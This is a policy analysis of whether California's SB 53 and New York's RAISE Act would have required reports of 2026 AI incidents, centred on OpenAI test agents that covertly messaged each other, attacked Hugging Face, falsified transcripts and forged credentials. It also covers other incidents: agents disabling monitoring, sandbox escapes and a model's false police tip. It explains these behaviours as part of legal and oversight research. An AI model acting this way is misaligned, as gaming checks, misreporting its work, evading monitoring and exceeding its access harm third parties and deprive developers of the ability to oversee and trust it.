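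Over several days, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. From 13 to 19 July, agents also moved through OpenAI's own network until they had full administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its products or its customers' data.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had publicly linked it to OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, its security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, its staff made the connection on 20 July, and it told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. The California Attorney General's Office instead says, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, that OpenAI claims to have learned it had lost control of its agents only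 after Hugging Face informed it of the attack.

### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers study how its agents had behaved, and the researchers published their findings on 26 August. Two work for METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment from the company, and had access to more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

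Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had discovered a way to leave each other messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to cheat the program that scored the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring program worked, although press accounts often said that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents that joined the attack realised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the others to cheat.

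The agents' tampering with their own records matters most for SB 53. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts to check that they had solved each task in the intended way, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in doing this, and some succeeded. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, some recorded commands differed from those the agent had actually run. All the falsification the investigators saw was on a small scale. Wherever the agents reasoned explicitly about it, they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people, and they seemed to have no interest in falsifying the record of their own reasoning.

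The investigators concentrated on the week from 7 to 13 July, so their findings leave out most of the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May, and that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The finding that agents were not trying to fool people therefore applies only to the transcripts from that week, and agents may have behaved differently at other times.

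### What officials said in August

On 10 August, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at Cal OES, testified that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan expressed her doubts about compliance at the hearing.

Snow spoke 16 days before the investigators published their findings, so Snow could not have taken the falsified transcripts into account unless OpenAI had already told Cal OES about them. Snow's opinion deserves some weight because Cal OES receives the reports, but SB 53 gives the agency no power to settle what the definitions mean. If the state sued over a missing report, a court would interpret the definitions independently.

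It seems clear that SB 53 applied to the models. OpenAI describes its research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) treats both as frontier models.

### The kinds of incident that require harm

SB 53 requires a loss of control to be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury. Hundreds of agents left the environment that OpenAI had put them in and attacked another company for days, which nobody at OpenAI intended. Loss of control is the obvious description of this, but nobody was hurt, so it did not have to be reported on that ground.

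The rule on theft of weights did not require a report either, for the same reason. OpenAI says it quarantined the research model's weights after the incident, and it has not said that the agents copied or changed them. Even if they had, the rule would have required a report only if someone was injured.

Whether the attack counts as harm from a catastrophic risk is slightly less straightforward. It matched two of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists, since the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the harm was too small to qualify. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, and the law's threshold is $1 billion.

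One could still argue that a catastrophic risk had come about, though OpenAI would probably win this point. Many companies use software, models and data from Hugging Face, and the agents held credentials for its production systems. If the agents had planted malicious code that spread to those companies, the losses might have been enormous. On this argument, there was a real risk of a disaster above the threshold, and some harm resulted. But this depends on reading the entry to include smaller harms, which is the less natural of its two possible readings. The risk must also have been foreseeable and material, and the agents were trying to pass a test, not to damage Hugging Face's users.

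### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The remaining entry, on deception, applies only if several conditions are all met. Arnold and Llerena reviewed the conditions in July and found it uncertain whether each was met. They noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The investigators supplied that information a month later.

An agent that makes its transcript show a command it did not run has put false information into records its developer depends on. OpenAI's monitoring tools read what agents did as well as what they reasoned, so a false entry could mislead those tools whatever the agent's motive. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents also forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal systems on 13 July. Using a forged pass to get past a human guard is a deceptive technique, and it seems no different when a computer does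 the checking. Checks on who may use a system are also "controls" in the ordinary sense of the word.

OpenAI could reply that the law requires deception "against the frontier developer to subvert" its controls or monitoring, so the deception must have that purpose. The agents were trying to fool a scoring program, which measures a model's skill and does not restrain or monitor it. Almost any skilled hacker uses stolen or forged credentials, so counting the agents' forged credentials as deception would make nearly every attack by a model on its developer's network deceptive. Legislators may have meant something narrower, such as a model lying to the people who supervise it. Arnold and Llerena also mention that the agents may have been using every available means to finish their task, without intending to deceive anybody.

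Fooling the scorer still misleads OpenAI, because the company runs such tests to find out what its models can do and which safeguards they need. A factory worker who falsifies an inspection record to get past an automated check has deceived the employer, even if no manager ever reads the record. The agents were trying to look better at hacking than they were, but the law doesn't distinguish between exaggerating an ability and hiding one. Exaggerating is less dangerous, because it would tend to make the company's safeguards too strict rather than too weak. This condition was probably met, though the evidence consists of small falsifications and one disputable use of forged credentials.

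### Does SB 53 exempt tests?

KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running", and Mission Local described the law as covering incidents that happen outside an evaluation. But the law's exemption is narrower and applies only to tests designed to elicit deception of the developer.

OpenAI designed ExploitGym's runs to elicit hacking of practice targets inside the agents' sandboxes. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the exclusion arguably did not apply, because the test was not meant to produce this kind of deception or an attack on a real company.

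The best argument for the exemption is that deception was to be expected, because OpenAI asked powerful models to find their way around security with their usual safeguards removed. California supports the factual part of this argument in its complaint, where it calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But a test can have a foreseeable result that it wasn't designed to produce, such as a crash during a test of a lorry's brakes.

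Some of the agents' conduct also took place outside any evaluation. OpenAI traces the first unauthorised messages to a training run on 12 May and the first unauthorised internet access to 26 May. The exclusion does not mention training. To be reportable, those earlier events would have to meet the other conditions on their own, and there is little public evidence about whether they involved deception.

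A test by Anthropic shows the exclusion's limits. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then found a route to the wider internet. If it had used deception to get out, Anthropic could say that it had designed the test to elicit the deception. That would be harder to argue for anything the model did after completing the challenge.

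The press's broader version of the exemption could do damage if companies adopted it, because it would exclude incidents during testing from being reportable as deception. Most of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 happened during testing.

### Had the risk of catastrophe increased?

The remaining condition is that the deception happened "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest to satisfy. They accepted that better hacking raises the stakes, but said the same is true of most improvements in AI. They considered that the break-in, which caused limited losses and no injuries, fell far short of an event that kills dozens of people.

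The opposite case starts with OpenAI's description of the incident as a "warning shot". The company said that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents could now get around technical controls, work together through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. This comes close to the law's description of how a catastrophe might happen. One of the investigators also called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

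Some evidence also suggests that the danger had grown recently. In February, OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in its Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). After the July break-in, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" threshold, the next one up. Moving up a category within six months would be a material increase in risk on almost any baseline.

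However, under the law, the deception itself must have demonstrated the increase in risk. The agents' ability to break into Hugging Face is alarming, but the entry does not cover hacking as such. The agents also made small changes to test transcripts to get a better score, but these are much weaker evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely, and the scoring program didn't read the transcripts. The forged credentials connect the deception to the risk more directly, since the agents used deception to gain power over the company's systems. But OpenAI had deliberately removed safeguards for the test, so the agents' behavior may not show how its models would behave with the safeguards in place.

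OpenAI could reasonably have concluded either that it had to report or that it did not. The connection between the deception and a catastrophe is weak, but SB 53's instruction to read the act liberally favours reporting. Snow's testimony was more definite than the law is. A cautious company would have filed a report, which would have taken very little effort.

Arnold and Llerena criticize the law more generally for making the duty to report depend on whether an incident involved deception or revealed a greater danger. Often nobody can tell until someone has investigated, and incident reports are supposed to start that investigation. In this case, the public learned about the falsified transcripts only because OpenAI chose to let investigators in.

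### The same break-in under other laws

If the same thing happened in 2027, with the RAISE Act in force, the definition of an incident would be identical, but New York's reasonable-belief test would make it harder for the company to resolve doubts in its own favor. Staff who had seen falsified transcripts, forged credentials and a successful attack on another company might well have grounds to believe that an incident had occurred. But New York's geographical limit might exclude the unreleased research model, which did most of the damage.

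The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have been much easier to apply. The agents did things no user had requested, and OpenAI's technical controls failed badly, so the event fits two entries on that version's list. Nobody would have needed to decide whether the agents had deceived anyone or what the test was designed to elicit, only whether the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. It probably did. OpenAI itself describes the attack as a warning to the world, which is fairly good evidence, and this version counts evidence from the whole event, not only from the deception.

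SB 1047 would probably have led to the same result in a similar way. Senator Wiener told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident. He wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress at the time, but the text of the bill supports his claim.

### The other incidents of 2026

Hugging Face was one of several victims. By the end of September, *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) listed incidents involving OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems. Reuters had also linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover any of these. KQED describes another OpenAI case, in which a pre-release model escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers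 share code. OpenAI disclosed it on 20 July, the day before it announced its part in the Hugging Face attack.

In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. The actions included the visa applications already mentioned and a false tip about unsolved murders, which one version submitted to the Philadelphia police. Their system marked the tip as spam. The same month, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

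The table applies the two definitions to these cases, using the facts known by early December and treating every model as a frontier model. Some may have been too small to qualify. For example, the false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the company's line of smallest models.

| Incident | SB 53, and the RAISE Act from 2027 | June 2025 version of the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website (May) | Not reportable, unless the agents also deceived OpenAI in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk | Fits the entry on autonomous behaviour, but one website may be weak evidence of increased risk |
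| OpenAI model escapes a sandbox and posts to GitHub (disclosed July) | Not reportable on the known facts | Fits the entries on autonomous behaviour and failed controls; the risk is arguable |
| OpenAI agents gain administrator access to a company research cluster (July) | Arguable, because agents had forged credentials inside the company | Probably reportable |
| Meta's models enter outside organisations' systems | Not reportable on the known facts | Probably reportable if the access was serious |
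| Anthropic's models enter outside organisations' systems | Not reportable on the known facts | Probably reportable if the access was serious |
| Claude acts without permission on live websites (Anthropic's October report) | Not reportable: no injury, and the false tip deceived the police, not Anthropic | Fits the entry on autonomous behaviour, but most cases probably showed little increase in risk |
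| OpenAI's internal agents suppress alerts and disable monitoring (October) | The likeliest to be reportable, if the agents actually did this and hid it from staff | Probably reportable |

The last case comes closest to what the entry on deception describes. OpenAI was using these agents for its own work, so the exclusion for tests would not apply unless the company had discovered the problem in a test designed to find it. An agent that silences an alarm is plainly interfering with monitoring, but it is unclear what these agents did. There was no incident if OpenAI found only that they were able to disable monitoring, but if they had done so to conceal their actions, the company would have needed a good reason not to report it.

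The entry covers only deception of the developer, so deceiving the government is not enough to require a report, even with a false tip like Anthropic's that could have wasted detectives' time on a murder investigation.

Even the wider definition in the June 2025 version might not have covered every incident in the table. A company could have argued that many of them had not increased the risk of critical harm, and it might well have been right about a few web sessions in which an AI misbehaved. That dispute would have been about how dangerous each event was, whereas the current definition excludes most of these incidents before that question arises.

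### What companies have told the state

There is no public record of any developer filing a critical safety incident report under SB 53, but the reports are confidential, so some may exist. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities about the Hugging Face attack. Those authorities may or may not have included Cal OES.

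Other evidence about compliance is thin. In February, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" with the law. The dispute was about how OpenAI released the model, so even if the watchdog was right, that would not show whether the company reports incidents.

OpenAI told the office of California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the state's complaint. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) notes that the accompanying press release gives the number as "at least 80". Some of these cases may have been trivial, but the entry on loss of control would not have required a report on any case in which nobody was hurt. The state learned the number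 because it was already investigating OpenAI over an attack that had made headlines.

The order in which companies came forward also suggests that disclosure depended heavily on publicity. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own break-ins within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web. They may have been looking harder for such incidents by then, or thought disclosure would do them less harm once a competitor had gone first. Without the attack on Hugging Face, which the company had already made public, officials might not have heard about the others when they did.

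### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In September, California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) says it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

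The lawsuit does not appear to depend on SB 53. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). A public nuisance is, roughly, conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large. Bonta argues that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The remedies also suggest that the suit does not depend on SB 53, because Headwaters Wire reports that the state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation, and SB 53 sets penalties differently.

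The state could still try to use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, since a practice that breaks another statute can count as "unlawful" under that law. The most promising breach would concern OpenAI's safety framework rather than incident reporting. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for, and SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework.

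The state's claims about the models are hard to reconcile with Snow's testimony. According to Boone, the complaint alleges that OpenAI developed models that "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" and warns that a future loss of control could endanger any product that relies on a computer or an internet connection. These allegations resemble two of the conditions in the entry on deception, but they are not identical, since proving a public nuisance does not require showing a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single event. Even so, Cal OES told legislators in August that the attack fell short of the reporting threshold, and three months later the state's chief lawyer described the same company's models in language close to the law's own.

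Only the Attorney General can seek penalties for a missing report, and Bonta may have sued under other laws because such a case would be hard to win. OpenAI's lawyers would quote Snow, and the state would have to prove that deception had shown a material increase in catastrophic risk. The laws he chose also offer more than the civil penalty in SB 53. The lawsuit asks a judge to make OpenAI change how it operates and give up profits from the practices in question. The penalties in this lawsuit could be small. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, they would total $400,000, though it might count violations quite differently.

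OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company has published since July and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI published far more about the Hugging Face attack than a report to Cal OES would have had to contain, but the lawsuit concerns information that OpenAI has not published. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoena with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications, and refused to give details of the full set of incidents. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to produce those records, which SB 53 gives Cal OES no power to do.

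## Would a report arrive in time to be used?

Even when the law clearly requires a report, it can arrive too late for anyone to use. Four delays come between an event and a response from outside the company. The developer has to discover the event, and only then does the legal deadline for filing a report start to run. After the developer files, state officials have to review the report, and then either pass it to someone who can act on it or publish what they have learned. Legislators argued about whether the filing deadline should be 15 days or 72 hours, but in several incidents of 2026 discovery alone took weeks or months.

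### How long discovery takes

OpenAI's agents left their first unauthorised message on 12 May and first reached the internet without permission on 26 May. By OpenAI's account, an internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, within days of the first internet access, but the people who led the security response in early July did not know about the message board or see why it mattered. The company did not understand what was going on until about seven weeks after the internal team saw the behaviour.

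OpenAI had another chance on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, and that the people on call decided the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

Anthropic found its first cases by searching records of past test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing 141,006 runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had identified three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. In a letter to the company, Representative Greg Casar complained that this incident had gone undetected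 for roughly three months, and he saw nothing in Anthropic's answers to suggest that its own systems would ever have caught it (Casar, 2026).

The false tip to the Philadelphia police went undisclosed for almost as long. Claude submitted it on 18 July, while making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The 81 days between those dates include the time Anthropic needed to find the tip and the time it then took to tell the police.

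| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised message between OpenAI's agents | 12 May | A team saw such messages in late May; the company connected the agents' activity to Hugging Face on 20 July | About 2 weeks, or 69 days |
| OpenAI's agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three break-ins | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
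| Claude's false tip to the police | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days |

Victims do not reliably detect incidents themselves. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected theirs. The Philadelphia police found the tip in their website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

Monitoring has probably improved since then. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into types, that watches for models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting onto the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works well, it would cut a lag of three months to minutes. It might not have caught the false tip, because that model was supposed to use web pages and went wrong only in what it did on them.

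The harm conditions in both laws add a further lag that internal monitoring cannot remove. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and concluded that criteria work only if somebody holds the data they depend on. For weight theft, both laws make the report depend on an injury that the developer may never hear about, in which case the detection lag never ends.

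### What a shorter deadline saves

If a developer takes D days to discover an event and then uses all the time allowed, the state receives the report after D + 15 days in California and D + 3 days in New York. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours therefore saves 12 days, however long discovery takes. As a fraction of California's total wait, the saving is 12/(D + 15).

Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours cuts the wait for a report by 80% if the developer discovers the event at once. For the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI recognised after 9 days, the cut would be 50%. If the count starts from the first unauthorised message, 69 days before OpenAI made the connection, the wait falls from 84 days to 72, or by 14%. These figures assume that the incidents were reportable, which most of them probably were not.

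Reporting twelve days earlier can still matter a great deal while an incident is going on. If thieves are using a stolen model, or agents are still inside another company's network, an early report may help the next victim protect itself. It matters much less if the incident ended long ago.

A shorter deadline would have gained the state little in July, because the companies went public quickly. OpenAI announced its part in the attack one day after making the connection, before a report would have been due in either state. Anthropic published its incidents six days after identifying them. A 72-hour report would have been due on 27 July, the day Anthropic notified the affected organisations, while a 15-day report could have come more than a week after Anthropic's announcement. The deadline matters more for incidents that a company would prefer to keep quiet.

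New York's reasonable-belief test could make a report arrive earlier by more days than its 72-hour deadline does. Suppose New York's law had been in force, with an incident definition wide enough to cover agents secretly communicating and getting onto the internet. The facts that staff had on 27 June might then have started the 72 hours, and a report would have been due on 30 June, 11 days before the first commands ran on Hugging Face's servers. A 15-day deadline that started only when the company fully understood the incident, on 20 July, would have ended on 4 August. The earlier trigger accounts for 23 of the 35 days between the two due dates, and the shorter deadline accounts for the other 12. But under the actual definition, the company would have had no reason to report in June, since nobody was hurt and there was little sign yet that agents were deceiving their developer.

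A tighter deadline could also make matters worse. Both deadlines run from what the developer learns, so a company that searches its records carefully takes on reporting duties that a careless one avoids. Shortening the deadline makes that difference slightly larger unless the law also requires companies to look for incidents.

### How much research a delay can hide

Short-timeline forecasters worry about delay because a company's research may speed up. If the AI R&D multiplier is m, then in t days the company makes as much progress as it would have made in m × t days without AI's help. At a multiplier of 10, the company would make 150 days' worth of progress before a report that takes 15 days arrives, and 30 days' worth before one that takes 72 hours.

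The table applies the formula to the two deadlines, the longer OpenAI lag, and the three-month schedule on which large developers normally send the states their summaries of internal-use risk. The multipliers of 10 and 50 are the AI 2027 scenario's figures for June and September 2027.

| Delay | Multiplier of 1.5 | Multiplier of 10 | Multiplier of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days (New York's deadline) | 4.5 days | 30 days | 150 days |
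| 15 days (California's deadline) | 22.5 days | 150 days | 750 days |
| 69 days (OpenAI's detection lag) | 103.5 days | 690 days | 3,450 days |
| 90 days (summary cycle) | 135 days | 900 days | 4,500 days |

Research advances as far in three days at a multiplier of 50 as in 15 days at a multiplier of 10. New York's shorter deadline therefore makes up for a fivefold rise in the speed of research. In AI 2027, that rise takes about three months. Suppose officials accept being 15 days behind when research runs at normal speed. To miss no more progress than that, they would need reports within 36 hours at a multiplier of 10 and within about 7 hours at 50, which is too little time for any company to investigate an incident properly.

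The three-month wait is the worst case, for something the company learns just after sending a summary. The average wait would be half as long, which at a multiplier of 10 would leave the equivalent of 450 days unreported. The cycle can also be longer than three months. Under the statutory text on Cal OES's reporting page, a developer can specify another reasonable schedule in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to any change.

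The formula makes several assumptions:

- The multiplier stays the same during the delay. In AI 2027 it rises from 10 to 25 at the start of August, so the three months from June to August contain about 1,385 days of ordinary progress, compared with 920 at a steady 10.
- Only better algorithms count. If computing power keeps growing at its normal pace, 15 days at a multiplier of 10 hide only about 80 days of AI progress as a whole.
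- Officials learn nothing from other sources in the meantime, such as product releases, leaks or the news.
- The report would reveal the progress once it arrived.

The last assumption is the weakest. A report under either law only has to describe an incident, and a company could do that accurately without mentioning that its research was running ten times faster. The figures are therefore best treated as upper limits on what a prompt report could save. They also don't measure danger, because 150 days of progress might produce a model that can design a pathogen or one that is somewhat better at working with spreadsheets.

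### How fast AI is speeding up research now

The multiplier is probably still low. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to most code changes, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

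A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a rather different account. He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The situation may have changed between the two statements, since the company released several models that autumn. Both statements may also be true. A steady rise in capability does not show that the multiplier is 1, because the multiplier compares progress with what it would have been without AI. If each advance is harder to find than the last, AI could be doing a lot of the work needed just to keep progress on trend.

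The research group Epoch AI tested the harder part of research directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen, and let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Neither came close to matching it. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method. This is one task, and companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, the results suggest that AI was much better at writing code for researchers than at replacing them.

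Kokotajlo's guess that AI now doubles the speed of the companies' software engineers fits this evidence reasonably well. Engineering is only part of research, so the multiplier for research as a whole would be lower than 2. At 1.5, New York's deadline would bring a report 18 days of ordinary progress sooner than California's, but a detection lag like OpenAI's would delay it by more than 100. For now, a state that wants earlier news of AI progress would gain more from better monitoring inside companies than from a shorter deadline. If the multiplier reaches 10, neither deadline would keep officials nearly up to date, and they would need some kind of continuous access.

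### Deadlines in Europe and in US cyber law

The EU's deadline for the most common kind of incident in 2026 falls between California's and New York's. The AI Act's deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days apply to makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. An amendment has postponed the duties for those systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A separate article, which has applied since August 2025, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days.

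The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets reporting deadlines. A developer that has signed it must send a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of a model's weights), 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The developer must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final version within 60 days after that.

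The code's required updates are more useful than a first deadline of 5 days instead of 3 or 15. OpenAI could have said little on 25 July about why its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but by late August it had a full technical report. The code would require the company to send officials a second account, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act let the company decide whether to send one.

US cyber law is the closest model for New York's deadline. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a major cyber incident, from when they reasonably believe it happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. These requirements take effect only when the final rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024, and in 2025 it moved its target for the final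 rule from that October to May 2026, four years after Congress set the 72-hour deadline. CIRCIA also puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the attack, so if an AI company's model broke into a power company, the power company would have to report it, not the AI company.

CIRCIA requires any federal agency that receives a report of a cyber incident to pass it to CISA within 24 hours, so that a report filed quickly is not held up at the wrong agency. Neither state AI law has a comparable deadline.

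### Review and onward sharing

According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53's reporting system was meant to ensure that severe events are "tracked and addressed in a timely manner", but the act sets a time limit only for developers. Cal OES must review reports from developers, but the reporting section, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, doesn't specify how soon, what the review must cover or what should follow. The RAISE Act is the same in this respect. Both laws also let officials decide whether and when to send a report to anyone else.

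The only publication either law requires is a yearly summary. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, from California Agency Reports, the state's official list of such documents, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for Cal OES's first summary. The summary covers incidents the agency has reviewed, so a report still awaiting review on 1 January goes into the next year's summary. If incidents are spread evenly through the year, the average wait for publication is about six months. If the Hugging Face attack had been reportable and OpenAI had kept it secret, legislators might have read an anonymised sentence about it 234 days after the first unauthorised message.

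The events of July suggest that the most valuable use of a prompt report would be to warn other developers. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed its incident publicly, and it found three break-ins within a day. A confidential report to Cal OES would not have prompted that search. Both laws let officials send reports to other parts of government, but neither mentions sharing them with other AI companies. Officials could perhaps issue a general warning without disclosing the report, but there are so few companies in the field that competitors would soon guess whose agents had escaped.

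Companies can also directly tell the people who need to know. Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases that involved government websites and notified each agency concerned. It did so without going through a state, but it chose when to do it.

### What the two offices can do

Cal OES runs its AI reporting portal through the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which predates SB 53. According to Counsel Stack, the center's main legal task is to reduce the likelihood and severity of cyber incidents that could damage the state's economy, infrastructure or networks. It also coordinates information sharing with local and federal agencies, utilities and universities. Its staff should know whom to call if a model is attacking hospitals, so the center is a good place to send that report. It is a less obvious place to report that a model has been hiding its reasoning from its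 developer, because assessing such a report takes knowledge of how companies train and monitor models.

SB 53's reporting section also gives the agency no power to demand further information, inspect a company's records or order a company to stop using a model. Bommasani, a lead author of the California report, told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on the agencies responsible for it and the resources they receive.

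New York's office has fewer people but better tools. It had only just made its first full-time hire when California's law was nine months old. However, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers pay the costs of running the law, in shares that the Department of Financial Services sets, so the office should not have to compete with other public services for money. Every large developer must also give the office the names of three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving its questions, so an official who gets an alarming report will at least know whom to call.

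Since 2017, the department's cybersecurity regulation has required banks and insurers to report certain cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it also has experience with hurried first reports. It has less experience with AI models, and the people who understand them best can earn far more at the companies they would supervise.

Many governments have made similar arrangements. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) studied places with no frontier developer of their own and found that four in five of the bodies involved had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Most reporting duties there use channels built for other purposes, and almost no body that evaluates AI has the power to act on what it finds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer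 than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

A government with more expertise can test models itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten of its own test runs. A government that runs tests does not have to wait for a company to discover an incident, decide that it qualifies and write it up. But it can look for problems only in the models it is allowed to test.

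Neither state office can order a developer to stop using a model after an incident, although California's officials have proposed such a power. The closest provision in New York's law, according to the State Senate's text, forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file. If a company files on time and later reports that a model has escaped the company's control and caused an injury, the office must review the report, but the act doesn't give it the power to make the company switch the model off.

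## Can a law require the reporting of a capability gain?

A law can require companies to report a major new capability only if they can tell when the duty applies and officials can later check whether it did. Both states already require large developers to send some reports even when nothing has gone wrong, and those reports are the natural place to start.

### What companies must report without an incident

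Large frontier developers must send both states a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models, normally every three months. A company that wanted to report every six months could write to Cal OES, which would then have to argue that six months was unreasonable. New York's office could insist on three months, because the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026) allows a change only if the office agrees.

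Neither statute lists what a summary must contain. Because the requirement covers "any" assessment, a company that has made none has nothing to summarise. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) partly closes this gap by requiring large developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess risk from internal use, though they still decide how often to assess it.

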